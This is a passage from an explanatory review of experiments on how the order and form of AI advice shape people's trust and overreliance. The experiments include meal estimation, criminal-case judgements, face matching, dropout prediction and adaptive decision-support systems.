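Overall accuracy was also about the same, with participants finding the main source of carbohydrates in 56% of all meals with the AI-first designs and 57% with the forcing designs. Since participants did better with the forcing designs when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse with them when it was right. The published averages imply that they accepted correct advice about 72% of the time in the AI-first designs and 67% in the forcing designs. Forcing seems to have made people more selective, as the researchers intended, and perhaps a little more resistant to advice in general.

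The human-first flow's contribution is less clear because the main results pool the three forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the designs, but with only about 44 people per design, they could easily have missed a difference. Answering first may have caused the improvement, or waiting 30 seconds may have worked just as well.

Participants rated their trust in the AI's suggestions on a five-point scale. The average was 3.91 in the AI-first designs and 3.72 in the forcing designs. This difference was not statistically significant (the test result corresponds to p ≈ 0.09), although later papers sometimes cite the experiment as showing lower trust. One of them, discussed below, says the human-first flow reduced overreliance and generally lowered reported trust. The experiment did not establish either effect for the human-first flow on its own.

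People with a high "need for cognition", a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys mental effort, trusted the AI significantly less in the forcing designs (an average of 3.56) than in the AI-first designs (3.89). Among people with a low need for cognition, the average was 3.93 in both. Overreliance also fell more clearly in the high group, from 77% to 57%, than in the low group, where the fall from 50% to 37% was not significant. People who like to think may have caught more of the AI's mistakes and trusted it less as a result. But the researchers analysed the two groups separately, and a significant result in one group but not the other doesn't prove that the groups differ.

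### Does a first answer survive bad advice?

People who answer first may start with a good answer and then abandon it after seeing the AI's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated criminal cases. They modelled their AI on RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia use to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. Officials see RisCanvi's assessment before confirming or modifying it, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

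In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The statements in each case clearly pointed to guilt or innocence. The AI agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third, so it was about 66% accurate. The researchers did not disclose this accuracy.

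Both groups did the same two steps in opposite orders. The AI-first group confirmed or modified the AI's assessment, then gave a final judgement with the assessment no longer on the screen. The human-first group gave a judgement before seeing the AI's assessment, then confirmed or modified the assessment.

In the case with wrong advice, 66.2% of the human-first group judged correctly before they saw the AI's assessment, while 36.8% of the AI-first group judged correctly after seeing it. This shows that bad advice still influences people after it disappears from the screen, but not that answering first protects them, because the human-first group had not yet seen the advice. Once they had, 43.2% answered correctly, compared with 34.2% of the AI-first group at the same step, a difference that was not significant.

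Few people in either group accepted the wrong assessment. In the human-first group, 10 of 74 accepted it, 32 answered correctly, and the remaining 32 must have chosen "medium". In the AI-first group, 15 of 76 accepted it, 26 answered correctly, and 35 chose "medium". The bad advice mostly made people less certain, and a measure that only counts agreement with the AI would not capture this.

Correct advice, by contrast, improved people's judgments. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63.2% of the AI-first group judged both correctly after seeing its assessments, compared with 35.1% of the human-first group, who judged them without seeing the assessments.

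The second experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants and nine cases, and the AI gave wrong advice in three of them. This time, participants gave their own judgement of guilt, from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, the average judgement was 18 among people who had not yet seen the AI's assessment and 28 among those who had. When the AI wrongly suggested innocence, the averages were 80 and 71, respectively. There were no significant differences in the six cases where the AI was right, so the benefit of good advice did not reappear.

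Again, the advantage of answering first did not last. After seeing the AI's assessments, 21.1% of the human-first group accepted at least one of the three wrong ones, compared with 24.2% of the AI-first group. About 30% of each group gave the correct answer in all three cases.

People in the human-first group may have given up their first answers more easily because the final step asked them to confirm or modify the AI's assessment rather than revise their own. The AI's answer was therefore the starting point for that step in both flows, and could have anchored people's decisions in both. People might be more likely to keep their first answer if the flow brought them back to it.

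The experiments provide little evidence about reported trust. Agudo and colleagues asked about trust in the AI before and after the first experiment, but dropped the question from the second because it had not affected the results.

### When answering first raises trust

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) compared reported trust more directly in *Not All Trust is the Same*, using the university dropout task described earlier. They recruited 300 people online through Prolific, and 298 completed the study. They randomly assigned participants to an AI-first or human-first flow, with or without explanations. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students (73%). Its explanations named the three facts that best supported its prediction and highlighted them in the student's record. Participants imagined working in a student support office and were paid £3 regardless of how well they did.

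The flow had no significant main effect on reported trust. Instead, its effect depended on whether people saw explanations. The average ratings on a five-point scale were:

| | AI-first | Human-first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 3.09 | 3.34 | +0.25 |
| Without explanations | 3.25 | 3.20 | −0.05 |

Explanations raised trust by 0.14 points in the human-first flow and lowered it by 0.16 points in the AI-first flow. This is a real example of the interaction effect that the invented numbers illustrated at the start. This difference between flows may be one reason earlier studies disagreed about whether explanations increase trust.

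Spillner and colleagues call this a crossover, meaning that adding explanations changes which flow produces more trust. The evidence for a full reversal is weak, because the difference of 0.05 without explanations could easily be due to chance in groups of 72 and 78 people. A safer reading is that answering first increased trust when people also saw explanations and made little or no difference otherwise.

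Explanations helped only people who had already answered, perhaps because they could compare the AI's reasons with their own. If someone has just studied a student's record and noticed the failed exams and unpaid tuition, the AI looks sensible when its explanation lists the same things. Someone who sees the answer and the reasons at once has not yet formed any reasons to compare them with.

A second interaction fits this idea. People who said they had adequate or good knowledge of the subject reported more trust in the human-first flow, while people with little knowledge reported more in the AI-first flow. The researchers suggest that people who found the records easier to assess trusted the AI because it confirmed their own reasoning. This result is tentative because only 29 participants said they lacked the necessary knowledge, and participants rated their knowledge after the task, when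 the flow could have affected how knowledgeable they felt. The statistical model, which included flow, explanations and knowledge, accounted for just 8% of the variance in trust.

The results for reliance were more surprising, because people in the human-first flow were more likely to accept wrong recommendations, with or without explanations. Their odds of accepting one were about 1.6 times as high as in the AI-first flow. For example, if AI-first participants accepted 40% of wrong recommendations, human-first participants would accept about 51%. Overall agreement with the AI was also slightly higher in the human-first flow, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

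The increase in overreliance was statistically strong, but it was measured on the same four students for every participant. If something about those four records made people doubt a correct first answer, the result might not hold for other students. Human-first participants who saw no explanations accepted more wrong advice but reported about the same trust as everyone else.

### Trust depends more on agreement than on order

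A small experiment with future teachers suggests why answering first has little average effect on trust. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education* (2026), Wang, Ni and colleagues had 59 education students predict the final grades of 25 school pupils from information such as earlier grades, absences and study time. They assigned 29 students to an AI-first flow and 30 to a human-first flow. The AI was equally accurate in both, although the paper doesn't report how accurate it was. After each prediction, participants rated their trust in the AI's answer and their confidence in their own decision on seven-point scales.

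| Average rating | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Trust when person and AI agreed | 6.04 | 5.89 |
| Trust when they disagreed | 4.41 | 4.12 |
| Confidence when they agreed | 5.93 | 5.68 |
| Confidence when they disagreed | 5.94 | 5.26 |

Trust was slightly lower in the human-first flow, but not significantly so. In both flows, trust was more than 1.6 points higher when people agreed with the AI, a much larger difference. The researchers did not control when people agreed, so people may trust an answer because it matches theirs, or adopt it because they trust it. Still, if the flow's effect on trust depends on how often people find that the AI agrees with them, it could easily vary from task to task.

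Answering first significantly lowered people's confidence in their own decisions. People may find it easier to feel sure of a decision when they haven't already given a conflicting answer.

The paper also reports that the human-first flow "significantly increased users’ trust in AI". This comes from a second analysis that splits the flow's effect into separate paths. One path runs directly from the flow to trust, and another runs through confidence, because people who were more confident in their decisions also trusted the AI more. The increase appears only on the direct path. Adding the two paths together gives:

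total effect = direct effect + (effect of flow on confidence × effect of confidence on trust)

total effect = 0.40 + (−0.61 × 0.69) = −0.02

The human-first flow would increase trust if it left confidence unchanged, but it also lowered confidence, which reduced trust by almost exactly as much. Participants' overall trust was therefore about the same. Even the direct effect is uncertain, as its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.79.

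### Why did overreliance fall in one experiment and rise in another?

Buçinca and colleagues found less overreliance when people had to think first, while Spillner and colleagues found more. The experiments differ in many ways, and some of those differences explain the conflicting results better than others.

The meal experiment pooled three designs, which is a more serious problem than its choice of comparison group. If the "wait" and "on demand" designs produced most of the improvement, the meal and dropout experiments may not conflict about the human-first flow. The comparison group doesn't seem to explain the different results. All the AI-first participants in the meal experiment saw explanations, which can increase overreliance by making an AI look competent, and this could have made the forcing designs look good by comparison. But in the dropout experiment, answering first increased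 overreliance even when both groups saw explanations.

Differences in pay are an unlikely cause too. The dropout experiment paid participants a flat fee, while the meal experiment gave a $3 bonus to the best performer in each of three batches. With 260 people recruited, the bonuses averaged about three cents per participant. Neither task had real consequences for the people making the decisions. Spillner and colleagues point out that low motivation should have produced the opposite of what they found. Participants who didn't care would have accepted the AI's answer in the AI-first flow and kept their first answer in the human-first flow, because both save effort.

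Extra time doesn't guarantee better judgement. In the dropout experiment, human-first participants accepted more bad advice than AI-first participants, even though they took longer (16.4 minutes on average, compared with 13.8). The difference is about ten seconds per student, some of which they must have spent entering a second answer. The "wait" design in the meal experiment added 30 seconds before every suggestion, but the experiment was too small to show whether this worked better or worse than asking people for their own answer first.

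The kind of mistakes the AI made is a more promising explanation. In the meal experiment, a careful person could catch them. For example, if the AI overlooked rice, participants could see it in the photograph but not in the AI's list of ingredients. In the dropout experiment, the researchers chose the wrong answers at random, and each explanation listed the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction. A participant who checked a wrong prediction would therefore find plausible reasons to believe it, and thinking harder would not reveal the mistake.

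The criminal cases fit this explanation less well. The AI's mistakes there were obvious, since every witness statement in the second experiment contradicted them, but the human-first flow gave no lasting protection against accepting them. Perhaps few people needed it, because more than three-quarters of participants in both flows never accepted a wrong assessment. The instruction to confirm or modify the AI's assessment may also have cancelled the benefit of answering first.

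Undetectable mistakes might explain why answering first failed to help in the dropout task, but not why it made overreliance worse. None of the four mechanisms predicts that increase, though self-doubt might explain it. The future teachers were less confident when they answered first, especially when they disagreed with the AI, and in the 206 disagreements described earlier, people with less confidence in their first answer were more likely to adopt the AI's. Someone who struggles to judge a student and then sees the AI disagree may conclude that the AI knows better. Spillner and colleagues similarly suggest that people who had spent time on their first choice became more open to the AI's suggestion. No single experiment has tested this whole chain. Veterinary radiologists also agreed with an AI less often when they answered first, which conflicts with this explanation, although clinicians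 may not respond as lay people do.

### How large an effect on trust could these experiments have missed?

The flow could still affect trust even where the result isn't significant, but the published figures limit how large the average effect is likely to be. In the meal experiment, trust was 0.19 points lower with the forcing designs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.41 lower to 0.03 higher. In the dropout experiment, trust was about 0.10 points higher in the human-first flow when the groups with and without explanations are combined, with an interval from roughly 0.04 lower to 0.24 higher. Both experiments measured trust on five-point scales, but with different questions. The experiment with future teachers was too small to narrow the range much further.

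A change of half a point or more in average trust therefore looks unlikely in tasks like these. Smaller effects are still possible, and their direction may differ between people. In the meal experiment, trust fell by 0.33 points among people who enjoy mental effort, and in the dropout experiment it rose by 0.25 points among people who saw explanations. Each rating comes from a single session of at most a few dozen decisions, so these experiments can't show how trust changes after months of answering first and then finding out who was right.

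## What happens when advice appears only on request or under a condition?

AI-first and human-first flows both show people the AI's advice on every case. A designer can instead withhold the advice until the person asks for it or a condition is met, which might keep people from relying on the AI when they can manage alone. Simple versions change which advice people follow but have done little to improve accuracy. Systems that adapt to the person have led to better decisions in several experiments, although it isn't always clear that the adaptation caused the improvement.

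| Design | What the person sees first | What brings up more advice | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request | The case alone | The person asks for the recommendation | The person decides without the AI |
| After a disagreement | The case alone, until the person records an answer | The answer differs from the AI's | The first answer stands |
| Optional second opinion | The case and the AI's recommendation | The person asks for another opinion | The person decides with the AI's recommendation only |
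| Adaptive | Varies from case to case | An estimate, such as whether the person or the AI is likelier to be right | The system uses a different flow |

### Advice on request

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on selective advice that were preregistered, meaning the plans were recorded in advance. Participants living in Germany looked at pairs of photographs online and decided whether both showed the same man, as a border guard does when checking a passport. A real face-recognition program made a prediction for each pair and was right 92.5% of the time. Participants knew that it could be wrong, but not how often, and they never found out whether their own answers were right. The best-performing 10% earned a bonus.

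In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs. The prediction appeared automatically for half of the pairs. For the rest, participants had to press a key to see it, which they did in 26.5% of trials.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two flows. The odds of a correct answer were 0.93 times as high in the on-request flow as in the automatic one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.05. When the AI was right, people did slightly better if its prediction appeared automatically. When it was wrong, they did somewhat better in the on-request flow, though not significantly. The AI was wrong about only 12 of the 160 pairs, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of the on-request flow in those cases.

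The similar averages combine two opposite patterns. When people asked for the prediction, they followed it more often than when it appeared automatically, mainly in cases where it was right. When they didn't ask, they missed some correct predictions but also avoided being misled by some wrong ones.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the program's prediction, "match" or "mismatch". The program also calculated how similar the two faces were as a percentage, and any score above 60% counted as a match. This score appeared automatically for half of the pairs and on request for the rest.

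People asked for the score in 12.6% of trials, and more often when the prediction was wrong (19.9%) than when it was right (12.0%). After asking, they agreed with the AI less often than when the score appeared automatically. This made them less accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they were most accurate after asking for the score, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kokje and colleagues conclude that scores on request reduced overreliance, but this result doesn't support a conclusion that strong.

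A percentage alone also gives people little to reason with. Kokje and colleagues discuss an object-classification experiment by Papenkordt (2024) in which people could ask for written explanations. Asking for them made people rely on the AI more.

### People who ask are already unsure

The first experiment doesn't show that asking for advice makes people trust it more, because participants chose when to ask. They probably asked about the pairs they found hardest, and someone who can't decide has little reason to resist a prediction, whether or not they asked for it.

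Suppose an adviser feels sure about 75 students and unsure about 25. When the AI disagrees with her, she switches to its answer 10% of the time if she is sure and 70% of the time if she is unsure. If disagreements are equally common in both groups, her switch rate in an AI-first flow is 25%. In an on-request flow, she asks only about the 25 students she is unsure about, so her switch rate after asking is 70%. This rate is nearly three times as high because it covers only those 25 students, although she treats each student the same way in both flows.

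The second experiment supports this explanation. People agreed with the AI less after asking for a similarity score, whereas they should have agreed with it more if asking itself raised trust. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people asked for a prediction when they were undecided and for a score when they already doubted the prediction. In both cases, people's reasons for asking seem to have affected their agreement more than asking itself did.

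The fact that users follow the advice they ask for doesn't show that an on-request flow builds trust. A fair comparison covers whole flows, including the cases where nobody asked for advice. The face-matching experiments compared whole flows on agreement and accuracy, but not on reported trust.

Some people also hardly ever ask for advice. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) found that people with a high need for cognition were more than twice as eager to request help as people with a low one. An on-request flow may therefore leave people who dislike mental effort without advice, which prevents overreliance but also means they miss good advice.

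### Advice only after a disagreement

In the third face-matching experiment, each of the 86 participants judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 in an AI-first flow and 40 in a conditional flow. In the conditional flow, they answered first. If their answer matched the AI's prediction, they moved on to the next pair; otherwise, they saw the prediction and answered again. The researchers explained this rule in advance and told participants that a disagreement did not mean they were wrong.

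People did better with either kind of advice than without AI. Their accuracy was 93.2% in the conditional flow and 92.3% in the AI-first flow, but the difference was not significant. The AI alone was 92.5% accurate, and the conditional flow's margin over it is too small to mean much.

Participants switched to the AI's answer in 43.6% of disagreements. The published percentages make it possible to work out what happened in all 3,440 decisions in the conditional flow:

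| AI's prediction | First answer | Advice shown? | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No | 2,844 | 2,844 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | 338 | 200 | 138 |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | 192 | 161 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | No | 66 | 0 | 66 |

Advice led participants to correct 200 mistakes and make 31 new ones, which raised accuracy from 88.3% to 93.2%. Relative AI reliance was 59% and relative self-reliance was 84%, compared with 10% and 86% for the dermatologists. The face-matching participants were therefore far more willing to accept good advice and about as good at resisting bad advice.

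The last row of the table shows the 66 cases, or 1.92% of all decisions, in which the person and the AI made the same mistake. Because they agreed, no advice appeared and the person had no second chance to answer, so this design could not correct these mistakes. Participants also knew that advice appeared only when they disagreed with the AI, so they could take its absence as confirmation that they were right.

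The size of the blind spot depends on two things:

blind spot = AI's error rate × share of those errors that the person also makes

blind spot = 7.5% × 25.6% = 1.9%

People and the AI tended to get the same pairs wrong. Participants' first answers were wrong for 10.6% of the pairs that the AI got right, but for 25.6% of the pairs that it got wrong. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, the blind spot, where both are wrong, would have been only about 0.9% of decisions. A less accurate AI would make it larger, reaching 6.4% if the AI were right 75% of the time and the mistakes overlapped to the same degree.

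When the AI was wrong, people gave a wrong final answer in 97 of 258 cases in the conditional flow, compared with 73 of 258 in the AI-first flow. Kokje and colleagues attribute the difference to cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake, and people get no warning of such mistakes in any flow. They report that the conditional flow did better when those cases are excluded.

That comparison is unfair because it removes people's own mistakes from one flow but not the other. The same problem affects the finding that overreliance fell from 2.12% of decisions in the AI-first flow to 0.9% in the conditional flow. Only the first figure includes people who would have made the same mistake alone.

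Participants also rated their confidence after each disagreement. They felt more confident when they correctly rejected bad advice than when their final answer was wrong. But when good advice led them to correct a mistake, they felt no more confident than when their final answer was wrong. Kokje and colleagues take this as a sign that people are sceptical of advice that contradicts a judgement they have already made. They did not ask about confidence in the AI-first flow, so the flow may not be the cause.

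### Optional second opinions

A designer can also show the AI's recommendation from the start and let people ask for a second opinion on it. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in *Does More Advice Help?* by asking people recruited on Mechanical Turk to classify 20 film reviews as positive or negative. The AI was right about 15 of them. The second opinions came from other crowd workers, who had judged the same reviews without AI. Some had agreed with the AI on about 77% of the reviews, and others on 30%.

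In the first of three preregistered experiments, with 428 people, the second opinion appeared automatically. Opinions from workers who usually agreed with the AI reduced overreliance by 12 percentage points but increased underreliance by 6. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not change significantly. In the second experiment, with 516 people, attributing the opinion to another AI rather than to a person made no significant difference.

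Disagreement seemed to make people doubt the AI, whether or not the AI was right. Lu and colleagues therefore hoped that people would ask for a second opinion mainly when the AI was wrong. Their third experiment had 336 participants, and those outside the control group had to press a button to see a second opinion.

When participants had to request advice, only 34% of those who could consult a high-agreement worker and 39% of those who could consult a low-agreement worker ever did. Those who asked were only slightly more likely to do so when the AI was wrong. For example, among those who asked high-agreement workers, participants requested advice on 51% of the reviews that the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. Across all participants, having the option increased underreliance and did not significantly reduce overreliance.

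Results were more encouraging for the 31 people who consulted a high-agreement worker at least once. Lu and colleagues matched each of them with a similar person who had no access to second opinions. Overreliance was 47% among those who consulted a worker and 61% among their matches, with no significant increase in underreliance. Accuracy was not significantly different, at 73% for those who consulted a worker and 69% for their matches.

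Self-selection is a problem here too, because the people who asked for advice had less education and less programming knowledge than those who didn't. The researchers matched participants on these and other characteristics, including their scores on a short reasoning test, but couldn't match them on how unsure they felt or how open they were to advice. The statistical test may also overstate how certain the result is. The published standard deviations fit single decisions rather than averages for 31 people, so the test seems to treat each person's decisions as independent.

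### Choosing the flow case by case

When advice appears only on request, the person decides when to see it and may choose the wrong moment. An adaptive system controls the timing instead, based on an estimate of what the person needs.

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, based the choice on who was likelier to be right. Their participants predicted whether people in a US survey earned more than $50,000 a year, using details such as age, education and occupation. Each participant judged 20 people alone, which gave the system data for estimating that participant's accuracy, and then another 20 in one of five versions of the task. The AI was right 70% of the time. The results below come from 289 participants:

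| Version | What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The case alone | 72.1% |
| AI confidence | The recommendation and the AI's confidence, at once | 72.0% |
| Displayed estimates | The recommendation, with estimates of how likely the AI and the participant were to be right | 75.8% |
| Adaptive order | A human-first flow if the participant was likelier to be right, otherwise an AI-first flow | 76.7% |
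| Adaptive recommendation | An explanation every time, but the recommendation only if the AI was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

Only the adaptive order led to significantly more accurate decisions than the version with AI confidence. It also made people less likely to agree with wrong recommendations, but not significantly less likely to accept right ones. After answering first, one participant said, "I would stick to my own opinion." Reported trust did not differ significantly between the versions, but participants found the adaptive order more complex than the version with AI confidence.

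The experiment can't show that the benefit came from choosing the order case by case, because no group used a human-first flow for every case. People may have benefited simply from answering first some of the time. A fixed human-first flow might have done as well, without any estimates.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) made a better comparison in *Adjust for Trust*. They kept the human-first flow throughout and changed what came with the recommendation according to how much the user trusted the AI. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

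These ratings were closely related to what people did next. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Across tasks, the correlation between trust and the switch rate was between 0.80 and 0.95, compared with 0.24 among dermatologists. Part of this difference arises because Srinivasan and Thomason correlated each trust level with the average switch rate at that level, and averaging removes most of the variation between individuals and cases.

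The system added reasons in favour of the recommendation when trust fell below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust rose above 8. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. Compared with no intervention, supporting reasons reduced underreliance when trust was low by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. Reasons for doubt reduced overreliance when trust was high by 10% to 23%. A 10-second pause before the final answer also reduced overreliance when trust was high, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

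Other groups saw the same kinds of explanation on every problem, and they generally benefited less. Constant supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy. This suggests that the timing of the explanations mattered as well as their content. However, the explanations could change people's later trust ratings, so moments of low or high trust may not be fully comparable between groups.

The approach also worked when a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, replaced the simulated AI. At moments of low or high trust, people's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. Underreliance fell from 65.1% to 44.4% when trust was low, and overreliance fell from 56.4% to 42.4% when trust was high. Only 30 people used each version, and the model is small by current standards.

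Buçinca and colleagues had a system learn when to show or withhold its recommendation. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for fictional people with different goals and health problems. For each case, the system could give no help, show a recommendation with an explanation, show only the explanation, or offer the recommendation on request.

The researchers first recorded the decisions of 142 people who received these four kinds of help at random. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to the highest reward. The program took into account the type of problem, how uncertain the AI was, how much the person seemed to know about the subject, and the person's need for cognition. The researchers rewarded one version when people made correct decisions and another when people later did well without AI.

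In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the version that had learned to maximise accuracy led to significantly better decisions than every alternative, including always showing a recommendation with an explanation and choosing the type of help at random. The comparison with random help shows that variety alone did not produce the improvement. According to Harvard's engineering school, people using the learned system did better in many cases than both the AI alone and people without it.

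Helping people learn was harder. The version designed to do so produced significantly more learning than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only among people with a low need for cognition. A system that withholds answers so that people can practise may therefore make them less accurate at the time without making them more skilled later.

### Can a system tell how accurate a person is?

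A system that sets the order by who is more likely to be right needs a good estimate of the person's accuracy on each case. If it underestimates a doctor, it may show her a wrong diagnosis first and draw her away from the right one. Asking people how confident they are may not solve the problem, because in a small study by Ma and colleagues, participants' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

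Their solution was to model how each person makes decisions. After a participant had judged 20 cases alone, the system worked out simple rules that fitted the answers, such as predicting a high income for married people with many years of education. The participant could then correct the rules. For each new case, the system found the 10 most similar past cases with known answers and checked how many of them the participant's rules would have got right. Closer cases counted for more:

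estimated accuracy = average of [w × correct + (1 − w) × 0.5]

w = 2 / (2 + distance)

Here "correct" is 1 if the rules give the right answer for a past case and 0 if they don't. Suppose the rules get 8 of the 10 past cases right. If those 10 cases are identical to the new one, the distance is 0, w is 1, and the estimate is 80%. If they are all at a distance of 2, w is 0.5 and the estimate falls to 65%, closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

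Ma and colleagues tested the method on 30 people who judged all 40 cases without AI. The corrected rules predicted 80.7% of their later answers. The correlation between people's estimated and actual accuracy was 0.48, so the estimates explained only about 23% of the differences between people. When either the person or the AI was right, but not both, the method picked the right one 76.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a simpler rule based on the AI's confidence alone.

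A wrong estimate does less harm in the adaptive order than in some other designs. Participants still see the recommendation and make the final decision, so the mistake only affects whether they see the recommendation before or after giving their first answer. Withholding the recommendation is riskier. When people were more likely to be right than the AI but the AI's recommendation was correct, they did significantly worse if the system hid the recommendation than if it showed it after their first answer.

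About a quarter of the participants who saw the estimates doubted them, and a few lost confidence when their own figure was low. Ma and colleagues therefore suggest building the estimates into the flow rather than showing them as precise percentages. They also recommend checking that the estimates are reliable before using them in practice, and warn that their rules may not suit experts or tasks involving text or images.

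The same estimates could help when the person and the AI agree on a wrong answer, which disagreement-triggered advice misses. Ma and colleagues suggest that a system could encourage the person to think again, instead of confirming the answer, when it expects the two to agree but estimates that neither is likely to be right. They have not tested this idea.

Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about the user rather than modelling them in advance. It tries different kinds of support and gradually favours those that lead to better decisions. Srinivasan and Thomason object that this assumes people's responses to each kind of support stay the same, when experience with the AI may change how much they trust it.

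Adapting to trust instead of accuracy still requires a difficult estimate. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to infer trust from earlier interactions, for example from the AI's recent accuracy. They scored each method with F1, which reaches 1 only when a method finds every moment of low or high trust with no false alarms. None scored above 0.5, so for now a system would have to keep asking people how much they trust it.

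All of these methods also depend on knowing which answers were right. Ma and colleagues' method needs past cases with known outcomes, Modiste learns from the results of its choices, and Srinivasan and Thomason told participants the right answer after every problem. A university predicting whether students will drop out can get this information, although it has to wait for the outcome. Getting it is much harder in hiring, because an employer never finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done.

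## Does it matter whether the answer, the reasons or the evidence comes first?

Two systems can require the same things of a person but differ in what they show and when. Most AI-first systems show a recommendation with reasons for it. A designer could instead show only the reasons, show evidence for and against every option, ask the person questions, or let the person contribute something before the AI recommends anything. These choices can change which advice people follow. Their effect on reported trust is less certain, partly because some of the experiments didn't measure it.

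Most of the evidence is also about the form of the information rather than its order. To isolate the effect of order, researchers would have to give two groups the same answer and reasons in opposite orders. The online shopping experiment described earlier did something similar with AI summaries and customer reviews, and the summaries had more influence when they came first. Most other experiments add or remove information, or take everyone through the same stages in the same order.

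### Reasons without an answer

A recommendation with reasons attached encourages people to work backwards from the conclusion. An adviser who sees "likely to drop out" above three supporting facts has to judge whether those facts justify the conclusion, and the screen may not show the facts that point the other way. If the system withholds the conclusion, she has to reason from the facts to her own answer.

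Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested a design that shows the AI's reasons but not its recommendation, on the theory that people would study the reasons more carefully. Tim Miller has proposed a more radical design called evaluative AI, which need not recommend anything. The person chooses an option she is considering, and the system shows the evidence for and against it. An adviser who thinks a student will stay enrolled could look at the evidence for and against that, then at the evidence for and against the student dropping out.

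Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, compared both ideas with the usual design. They asked 302 people recruited online to judge whether the price of a house was low, medium or high from six features, including its age, its location and the quality of its construction. The system measured how strongly each feature supported a price range:

weight of evidence = log (share of houses in that price range with the feature / share of other houses with the feature)

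Suppose that 40% of high-priced houses are in a certain district, compared with 10% of other houses. The ratio is 4 and the weight is its natural logarithm, about 1.4, so being in that district is evidence for a high price. If 5% of high-priced houses are very old, compared with 20% of the others, the ratio is a quarter and the weight is about −1.4. For a very old house in that district, the two weights add up to zero. Adding the weights assumes that the features are independent.

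One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, and another saw only that evidence. The third could see the evidence for all three price ranges, also without a prediction. Everyone judged 12 houses, and the AI was right about six of them.

| | Prediction and reasons | Reasons only | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
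| Gave a different answer when the AI was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Time taken (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The error score takes into account how sure people were, so a confident mistake counts for more than a hesitant one.

Showing only the reasons didn't help. People gave the AI's wrong answers less often, but the drop in how often they gave its right answers was slightly larger. In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing, and those who saw only the reasons often ignored them and relied on the features of the house. They had trouble interpreting the evidence without knowing which price range it was about. Le and colleagues suggest that reasons alone may work better when they lead more directly to an answer, as they did in Gajos and Mamykina's task.

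Showing evidence for every option worked better. Compared with the usual design, it reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points and agreement with right ones by only 6.6 points, and people took no longer.

That was a good trade with an AI that was wrong half the time, but it would look worse with a more accurate one. If the percentages stayed the same, the losses would outweigh the gains once the AI's accuracy passed this level:

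break-even accuracy = 20.6 / (20.6 + 6.6) = 76%

Even this figure is generous to the new design, because someone who avoids the AI's wrong answer may still choose the other wrong one.

Le and colleagues call agreement with the AI's wrong predictions overreliance, but the term fits poorly for participants who never saw a prediction. The experiment also had no baseline group working without AI.

Hiding the AI's prediction also doesn't fully conceal it, because the system picks the price range with the highest total weight, and anyone who adds up the evidence can work out which one that is. The evidence for one expensive house pointed clearly to a medium price, and in the second experiment everyone who could compare the evidence for all three ranges chose "medium". Evaluative AI may stop people from accepting a bare answer too quickly, but it can't protect them from misleading evidence.

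The researchers measured speed, decision quality and agreement, but not reported trust. A standard trust questionnaire might not suit evaluative AI anyway, because many of the questions are about recommendations.

### What the answer adds and what the explanation adds

Another approach is to reveal the AI's output in stages and record what changes at each stage. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* did this with 27 master's students, who had to work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes and earned 10 shekels for each correct answer. The students' confidence predicted how readily they gave up their first answers.

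The students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw its explanation. They could change their answer at each stage. The explanation was either a short text written by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had most affected the AI's prediction.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
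| After its explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer improved people's accuracy but not their confidence, while seeing the explanation raised only their confidence. The explanation didn't help them spot the AI's mistakes either. In 206 trials that the researchers analysed in more detail, people were right 34% of the time when the AI was wrong, both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 65% to 62%, which could easily be chance.

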